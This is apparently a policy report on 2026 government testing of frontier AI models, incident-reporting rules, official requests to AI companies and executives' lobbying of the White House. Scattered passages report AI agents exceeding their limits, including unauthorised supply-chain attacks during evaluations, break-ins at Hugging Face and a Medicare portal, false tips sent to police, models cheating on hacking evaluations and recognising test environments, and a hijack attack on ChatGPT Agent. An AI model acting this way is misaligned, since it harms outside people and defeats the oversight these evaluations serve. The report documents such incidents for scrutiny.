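| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Tested, timing unclear | UK AISI | | |
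| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Apparently | US government | | |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Tested, timing unclear | UK AISI | | |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Yes, according to Google | US government | | |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, before general release, according to Google | US government | Up to 30 days, if under the June order | |
| Meta, models of 2026 | | | | |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | | | | |

The last two columns are nearly empty, although they would be the most useful for judging whether testing works. Companies have an interest in publicising that a government tested their model, but much less in disclosing that the test lasted five days or that they rejected half the advice.

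The British tests are better documented than the American ones. UK AISI tested whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them as research assistants. A company that relies on its models for safety work needs to know this, and ordinary capability tests would not show it.

UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out such activity without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had presented Astra as better at respecting the boundaries of its tasks, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both descriptions could be true, because a model may behave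 better on everyday work and worse in one kind of simulation, but customers who read only the launch announcement would not have learned about the simulation results.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing for hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful manipulation. Outside testers need not be government bodies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators tested the refusal policy of an early version, but its account of the release process does not name them.

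### Findings that led to fixes

The clearest evidence that companies act on government findings comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems, and UK AISI published its own account of the work.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after the government testers found a general way around them.

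These fixes are stronger evidence of government influence than most of what followed the White House and Seoul promises, because officials found specific flaws and reported them to engineers, who then repaired them. The companies might eventually have found the same flaws themselves, but their users would have been exposed for longer.

However, CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release, though early access had helped its staff understand how the product worked. The case therefore supports continued access to a model at least as much as it supports testing before release.

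Companies also have their own reasons to fix such flaws, which criminals could use to take over customers' accounts. A finding that gave a company reason to delay an important product would be a harder test of cooperation. When the US institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, known methods got round the model's safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic released it anyway. That was probably reasonable, because other models had the same weakness and this one was far less dangerous than those of 2026, but it shows that a poor result does not by itself stop a launch.

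Companies can also become more cautious because of their own tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on its own preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a hacking threshold in its safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it had expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls in response. If government testers had recommended the same measures a week later, they could easily have been credited with a decision the company had already made.

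### What testers can miss in a few weeks

Some dangers take longer to find than companies allow for testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Government institutes depend on the same release schedules, though the report was not about them in particular.

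Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. It introduced a 24-hour review before using the model widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use. A government institute with less access than the developer is likely to miss such behaviour too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release and continued monitoring.

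Short tests can also understate what a model can do. UK AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that limits computing power can make a model look safer than it would be if a determined attacker with a large budget used it.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent running in a sealed-off part of its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. This does not mean that the agent changed its behaviour. But if a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and neither more time nor a better agreement with the company would fully solve this problem. In July the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

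Testing has risks of its own, and a government that asks for models with their safeguards off takes on some responsibility for containing them. In 2026, during a routine UK AISI hacking evaluation, the AI agents being tested took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. It has since tightened the security of its testing systems.

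### Missing companies

Meta is the main large American developer missing from the voluntary testing agreements. SecureWorld wrote in May that every major American frontier laboratory took part in voluntary testing, but the five companies it listed as having agreements with CAISI did not include Meta. By August Meta was at least attending the White House talks.

A company with an agreement can also skip a test or hand over a model late. At Seoul, companies promised only to consider outside evaluations, such as those by their home governments, "as appropriate". Google had given earlier Gemini models to UK AISI, but in April 2025 it did not answer questions about whether either institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). It later told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. In December 2025 Google DeepMind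 announced a closer research partnership with UK AISI, which may well make early access more routine, though it is not a promise to submit every model.

None of the five CAISI agreements covers a Chinese developer. CAISI and UK AISI have jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. But UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so testing before release would be especially valuable.

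### Can a government stop a release?

UK AISI has no legal power to delay a model's release, even if its tests produce alarming results. The June order does not give American testers that power either. Developers still decide whether to participate and when to release, according to the law firm WilmerHale, as cited by Tech Times.

The US government can stop a model by other means, though. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not otherwise be sure of complying, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*.

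Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic objected that the weakness was minor and that GPT-5.5 had it too. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the company restored access around 1 July, after the department lifted the controls, which officials had never explained.

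After June, a company that declined a voluntary test risked having the government shut down its model once customers were using it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The criticism has some force, because a developer that wants to avoid an export order has good reason to cooperate with the testers but has no published standard to meet.

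But a licensing system would at least require the government to decide on each model, which the June order does not. Under the order, officials could let a dangerous model through without giving reasons, or stop a fairly safe one because of a quarrel with the company. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework.

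## Do companies comply when officials ask them to hold back or report?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to obey. More often officials ask, and in 2026 they made at least four specific requests that no law clearly required leading AI companies to grant. Only anonymous sources report the largest concession, a halt to research on breaking encryption. Anthropic gave the clearest refusal when it turned down a Pentagon demand despite threats to its business.

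| Request | Who asked | Answer | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause cryptography research (autumn 2026) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly paused | Anonymous sources; the companies' joint statement does not mention a pause |
| Report and fix incidents (October 2026) | The White House task force | Anthropic published an account the same day; little is known about other companies | The task force's published statement |
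| Do not widen access to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | White House officials | Unclear, but Anthropic released newer models in June | Press reports |
| Allow any lawful military use of Claude (early 2026) | The Pentagon | Anthropic refused | Public statements and court rulings |

### The pause in cryptography research

The encryption that protects bank transfers, private messages and most other internet traffic relies on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to put some of that protection in doubt. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress, in private conversations that went back to the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with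 enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

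The next day the two companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause or a request for one.

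Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 7 December 2026). Google's work had reportedly come to a near standstill in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. A day before the story ran, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

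The Reuters account is more specific and therefore probably the better guide, but it depends on two unnamed people. OpenAI did not dispute it and referred Reuters to the joint statement. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about research into code-breaking, including "who sees what when".

The companies' secrecy about their findings is easier to confirm than the pause, but it is weaker evidence of government influence. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. By December, Anthropic was publishing neither its methods nor the exact dates of its discoveries.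 But the July attacks did not affect any system in use, while the later findings concerned cryptography that people rely on. Security researchers often withhold such details until users have had time to protect themselves, so a careful company might well have kept quiet without being asked.

In the joint statement, however, the companies defend the research itself, calling tests of their models' cryptographic abilities best practice because systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks. They also cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had argued in Fortune that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries would carry on and find the same weaknesses.

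It is odd for two companies to endorse that argument while their own research is on hold. If the Reuters sources are right, the most likely explanation is that the companies disagreed with the request and followed it anyway. The pause would then be some of the best evidence that officials can change what these companies do, because the companies would not have chosen it themselves.

Goldwasser's argument against the pause is strongest if the pause is long. A short one could still help if it gave organisations time to move to newer encryption before there was a working attack to steal. But most organisations will need much longer than a few weeks. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the danger than almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned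 estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are for AI models in general, and the gap in code-breaking may be different.

Officials apparently want something firmer than a pause. Geo News reports that the NSA has shown companies proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research once the government classified it under such rules. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and foreign companies would do the work instead.

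### The instruction to report incidents

The October instruction concerned disclosure rather than restraint. In late September, Anthropic had discovered that one of its test models had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, and it told the department on 8 October. The next day, the task force's leaders stated that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

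The statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies and to the government's responsibility to protect its systems and national security, but it did not cite a statute. It called reporting a "critical national security obligation". The memorandum appears to be the September accord, which six companies had signed voluntarily, but the instruction applied to every AI company, whether or not it had signed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

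Officials also demanded that Anthropic in particular provide "immediate and full transparency" to the affected organisations and the public, and help anyone harmed. Late that day, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not identify the systems involved. The State Department and the Philadelphia police identified themselves, but Anthropic's report was at best partial compliance with the demand for full transparency.

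The instruction also probably did not cause the report. Anthropic had gone to the government before the task force issued any demand, and a company is unlikely to be able to investigate and write up several incidents in an afternoon. The officials may have sped up publication by a few days.

The instruction could have made more difference to slower companies. Fischer and Presta describe two earlier cases. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Anthropic itself took until late September to detect a false murder tip that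 its model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that the police complained about the delay, but a duty to report immediately can't help until the company knows that something has happened.

These cases provide a rough baseline. If companies now report incidents within days of discovering them, the instruction has probably had some effect. Nobody appears to have made this comparison yet, and it would miss any incident that a company kept secret. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, hacked companies and government evaluators.

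In response to the instruction, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. A week after the instruction, three agencies published voluntary guidance defining a "control incident", which the instruction had not done. According to Hoefer, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. Cases in which an attacker tricked the model do not count. The agencies also included near-misses and asked companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate root causes.

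This definition is much wider than those in state law. According to GovAI, California officials said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The break-in looks like a clear control incident under the federal guidance, but following that guidance is voluntary. In Europe, where reporting is a legal duty, OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient, though they doubt that the law clearly covered the event. With a statute, officials can at least tell a company that its disclosure is inadequate and cite the article it failed to meet.

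Companies also have a reason to tell officials as little as possible. A candid report would record what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which a prosecutor or plaintiff's lawyer would want. Five days after the instruction, the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps lead the task force, demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI hand over documents about safety incidents.

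Officials may have recognised the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, reports that in mid-November the task force advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily reported critical incidents. The post is a weak source and inconsistent about the date of the meeting. If it is right, within about five weeks the administration went from calling reports mandatory to offering an incentive for voluntary ones. Congress could end the uncertainty by creating a reporting system in law, which Thallam (2026) considers plausible in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*.

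### Who could use Mythos Preview?

It is unclear how far officials influenced Anthropic's first decision to limit Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. They became more involved later in April 2026, when the company wanted to let more organisations in. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Dario Amodei on 17 April, and the White House called the conversation productive. At the end of the month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had proposed adding about 70 companies and organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and that administration officials opposed this.

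Officials objected, reportedly for two reasons. The first was security, since each additional user creates another opportunity for the model to be leaked or misused. The second was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work with the model. The second reason is a customer's complaint about service, not a safety concern, and officials had no obvious legal ground for it. Axios had reported earlier that month that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview.

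The objection is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears. If Anthropic held back from adding the 70, the reason might have been a shortage of computing power, which the officials themselves suspected. Nor did Anthropic accept a lasting limit on models of this kind. It released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, less than six weeks after the report. The export order followed three days later. Nothing published connects it to the April objection, but it had more force, since it took both models offline until officials lifted it, while Anthropic could weigh the objection against its own plans.

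### The Pentagon's demand

This dispute differs from the other three because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions. A company that refuses such a request may be protecting a safety commitment.

Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and its usage policy restricted what the military could do with Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to accept most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to break the law and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product.

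Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the evening of the 27th. The department threatened to cancel the contract and to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. It also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to cooperate. This last threat was hard to reconcile with the first two, because it implied that Claude was essential to the military.

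Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it accepted the principle of all lawful uses that Anthropic had rejected.

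Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's instruction and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. As a result, Anthropic could work with most of the government that spring but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the designations were lawful.

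Anthropic continued to cooperate with the government on security after the dispute. By the autumn it was reporting its cryptographic discoveries to the government and reportedly halting research at the request of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. It also signed the September accord. A company can therefore refuse one part of a department on principle and still help another part a few months later.

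### Reasons, costs and threats

The cryptography request was narrow, and the companies could judge the reason for it themselves because their own researchers had found the weaknesses. It also went to three leading American rivals, so each could stop without falling behind the other two, which removes the usual objection to holding back. The pause frustrated researchers and may have reduced the American lead over China, but there is no report that it delayed a product or cost a company revenue.

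None of the four requests clearly tested whether a company would give up a major commercial release because an official asked. The Mythos objection came closest, but its effect is uncertain. There may be better examples out of public view. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this practice to a secret regulatory regime but does not name the models or explain what power officials used. If some of the companies agreed without an order, officials have more influence than the known cases suggest.

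The evidence on whether threats work is mixed. An explicit threat to Anthropic's business failed, perhaps because Amodei had already taken a public position and would have lost credibility with staff and customers by giving in. The NSA reportedly got its pause without threatening anyone. But by then every company had seen the government take two leading models offline over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. Executives probably remember that when the same government makes a polite request, and outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' compliance came from fear rather than persuasion.

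Four cases from one year and one administration cannot show how often companies comply. The cases are also not independent, because Anthropic is at the centre of all of them. Anthropic publishes more about its own failures than most AI developers and has had an unusually bitter quarrel with the government, so its conduct is weak evidence of how Meta or xAI would answer the same requests. The sample is also skewed towards conflict, because public refusals make news more readily than agreements made by phone, which may leave no trace.

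The cases support the modest conclusion that a leading developer can refuse the government under heavy pressure and stay in business. If the two Reuters sources are right, the cases also suggest that three competitors can stop valuable research for weeks because an intelligence agency asked. The second conclusion matters more for safety, and officials could easily strengthen the evidence for it. The NSA could publish the date and terms of its request, and the companies' replies, without revealing any mathematics.

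## Do executives' private talks with the president change policy?

Technology leaders also tried to influence the government in 2026. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier AI after last-minute phone calls. In September, his administration dropped a plan for an AI regulator after several chief executives privately objected.

The calls probably mattered both times, but they had less effect in May than the headlines suggested, because Trump signed almost the same order twelve days later. He disliked regulation before anyone called him, so it is hard to tell how much the calls influenced him.

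### The order that Trump did not sign in May

The order was mainly a response to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials spent weeks negotiating the text and argued over who should test models. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, the intelligence agencies wanted the job too, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already running much of the response to Mythos.

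Some of the disagreement was public. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

The draft offered companies a voluntary review, which was much weaker than Hassett's idea. Officials had briefed the leading developers on it, and at least two, Anthropic and OpenAI, indicated that they supported it. Officials also briefed David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He signalled that he could accept the text.

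On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, according to Lawfare's *AI Governance by Phone Call*. The same day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft executive order left open what the government would do if its tests showed that a model was dangerous. Late that night, Sacks began warning that the voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it.

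On Thursday morning, Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) still expected Trump to sign the order (*Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*). Sacks then phoned Trump without telling even his own staff, according to a Politico report summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due, with some of the executives already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

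Politico published the draft order on 22 May (Cai (2026), *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*). In the following days, some AI executives privately told WIRED that they did not know what a revised order might require or whether Trump would sign one (*The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*). He signed an order on 2 June, without a ceremony (Fortune (2026)).

### Two nearly identical texts

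The Federal Register published the signed order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with the May draft and finds two notable differences, shown in the first two rows below.

| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
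| Whom officials must consult at the Commerce Department | The director of its standards institute, NIST | The commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Basis for deciding which models qualify | Classified tests of hacking ability | The same |
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing | The section on frontier models does not authorise it | The same, word for word |

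The 90 days ended when the developer gave the model to its first outside partners, as The Washington Times (2026) explained. Press reports often described the 90 days as a period before public release, but the public could have waited longer than that. The June order measures its period from the same point.

Cutting the testing window from 90 days to 30 was a real gain for the industry, although some companies had wanted 14. It also leaves testers less time to find dangers that emerge slowly. But the 90 and 30 days are both maximums, and companies can decline to join the scheme.

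Sacks's main objection had no visible effect on the text. Lawfare pointed out that the draft already contained the clause ruling out licensing, and Trump signed that clause unchanged. The clause offers limited protection because it only governs how officials may read one section of one order, and a later president could replace the order. The export order issued against Anthropic's models ten days later relied on a separate power.

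The Treasury's critics did not get their way either. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that a technology industry source had asked what expertise the department had in software vulnerabilities. The signed order still has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for such flaws and help design the review of models.

The change at the Commerce Department seems to have resulted from rivalry between officials. It gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal role, and two weeks later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed him first among the people now running AI policy. There is no sign that any executive had asked for the change.

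Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the new order a "minor win" for the industry and thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight. BGR is a lobbying firm, so its staff have a reason to tell clients that lobbying is still worthwhile. The texts of the order and the leaked draft support Cooksey's reading, though, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the two as nearly identical.

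### Did the calls stop the signing?

The call from Sacks is the best documented. Politico's account came from a senior White House official, and Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that the call surprised White House staff.

The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. The Washington Post reported that both men also phoned Trump and helped persuade him not to sign the order. People familiar with the matter gave Semafor a similar account, adding that the order's critics found allies on the National Economic Council and among Vance's staff. Musk called the Post's report false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump after the decision, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

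Musk and Meta dispute only when their conversations with Trump took place. Axios put all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, so Trump could have made up his mind before he spoke to Musk or Zuckerberg. The times of the calls would settle much of this, but nobody has published them. Musk and Meta had a reason to play down their part, because the order would have let the government test models for dangers that worried many of Trump's own voters. Officials who had spent weeks on the text may also have wanted someone to blame.

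If Sacks alone changed Trump's mind, the episode is poor evidence about AI executives' influence. Sacks invests in technology companies but did not run a frontier developer, and he owed his access at least partly to his year as Trump's adviser.

There are two other explanations for the cancellation. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend. That is plausible given a day's notice, but it does not explain why Trump criticised the text. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

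Trump's dislike of regulation must have mattered, but it cannot explain the timing, since he presumably disliked it just as much on Wednesday, when his staff sent out the invitations. Most likely, Trump had not thought much about the details until someone he trusted told him what was wrong with them. If so, Sacks succeeded because he told Trump something Trump was ready to believe, and an executive who phoned to ask for stricter rules would probably have had less luck.

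The June signing does not fit either explanation well. The president hated regulation and friends had warned him about the order, but he signed it with one significant concession. The officials who wanted it still worked in the White House after the calls ended.

### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

The next dispute was about a permanent institution. In July, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an American "standards body" for AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He presented the idea to White House officials that summer, and some senior officials liked it.

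FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 securities firms and about 630,000 of their representatives. The firms pay for it and have seats on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and reviews changes to its rules.

The body White House officials had in mind would have tested advanced models for risks before companies deployed them widely. FINRA, by contrast, has almost no part in approving new investment products, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the plan. The AI body would therefore have copied FINRA's funding and structure, but its work would have been closer to what Hassett had suggested in May.

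According to 张, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, supporters thought such a body could attract enough technical staff and give every developer the same tests. But it would have lacked FINRA's legal basis. Federal law requires most securities firms to join FINRA, and a firm that FINRA expels cannot do business with the public. No law requires AI developers to join a comparable body, so unless Congress passed one, a developer could presumably have ignored the new body's findings or never joined.

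On an episode of the *All-In* podcast released on 21 August, Sacks proposed something looser, a voluntary industry body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films. He said Musk supported the idea. (Musk did not respond to a request for comment.) The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Sacks mocked the FINRA model as a system in which AI models would be "lined up in a queue" for approval.

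Sacks said he liked the film industry's approach because the association had prevented more intrusive government intervention by promoting its own standards. That is a reason for companies to want ratings, but it does not show that ratings would make AI safer. Film ratings work because parents can use them to decide what their children watch, whereas a hospital cannot use AI ratings to protect itself from a hacker who uses a badly rated model.

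Constantin (2026) argues in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the White House was only debating how much self-regulation to allow. This fairly describes the debate in August. Constantin also sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after officials hear from the industry, but the spring order does not fit it because the order was already voluntary before Sacks's phone call.

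### The August call

In mid-August, officials presented the FINRA-style plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump and Zuckerberg then discussed it by phone in the week of 17 August. Sophia Cai and Charles Rollet first reported the call publicly on 3 September. Later articles by other outlets add almost no independent evidence.

Those articles nevertheless disagree about who phoned whom. The headline of Constantin's article states that Zuckerberg phoned Trump, while Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Trump phoned Zuckerberg. The title of 张's article states that Zuckerberg privately phoned Trump, but its text reports that Trump placed the call. The original report cited a person familiar with the conversation who said that Trump had called first. Trump therefore probably did, though only one unnamed person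 is known to have said so.

More importantly, the sources disagree about what Zuckerberg wanted. A senior White House official with direct knowledge of the call said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. According to the person who said that Trump had called first, Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position and argued only that the body's appointees should share Trump's views on AI. Both of this person's claims make Zuckerberg look less like a lobbyist, so it would help to know whether the person had ties to Meta. Meta declined to comment.

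The two accounts are compatible. Zuckerberg could have stated his opposition and then asked for appointees who favored light regulation in case the plan went ahead. That would have been a major request, because those appointees would have run the tests and decided what counted as a dangerous result. Meta could easily have accepted a regulator with such a board.

If Trump did place the call, Zuckerberg's influence is harder to judge. Zuckerberg warned in an essay that August that a policy delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership". A president who phones a known critic of delay may want to hear an argument he already favours, and may have half decided before the call.

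The plan survived the August call, and the White House was still considering it on 4 September. On 17 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had each privately lobbied Trump against the body, and that the administration had not pursued it. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the three argued the body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report, adds that they objected to the body's composition and operation and preferred to keep the existing rules.

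This is better evidence of influence than the May cancellation. The executives reportedly wanted one specific outcome and got it, and the administration did not reverse itself twelve days later. The outcome also went against the wishes of two powerful officials, Wiles and Bessent, who had argued for stronger oversight. But Trump was saying at the time that slowing AI would help China and that the government's existing powers were sufficient, so he might have rejected the plan without any lobbying. Instead of adopting the plan, he signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. Gold reports that Zuckerberg helped to shape the accord.

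### Executives who asked for more

Some of the industry sided with the government in these episodes. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the May order. OpenAI was also seeking AI laws in the states. People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House had approved this effort, although an earlier order threatened states that passed unwelcome AI laws.

Executives were more cautious about the FINRA-style plan. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote approvingly of the idea in July, but in early September the company would not give an official position, and OpenAI and Google did not respond to reporters' questions about theirs. The companies that might have gained most from the plan did little to defend it publicly, while its opponents went directly to the president.

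Some executives demanded much more in public. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) contrasted such warnings with Trump's statement that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI.

Amodei then outlined legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but under his outline a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

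Musk backed a slowdown in the same month that the Journal reported he had lobbied against a body that would have tested models. He may have objected only because he expected his competitors to dominate it. Even so, officials who read only his public statements would have misjudged what he would tell the president.

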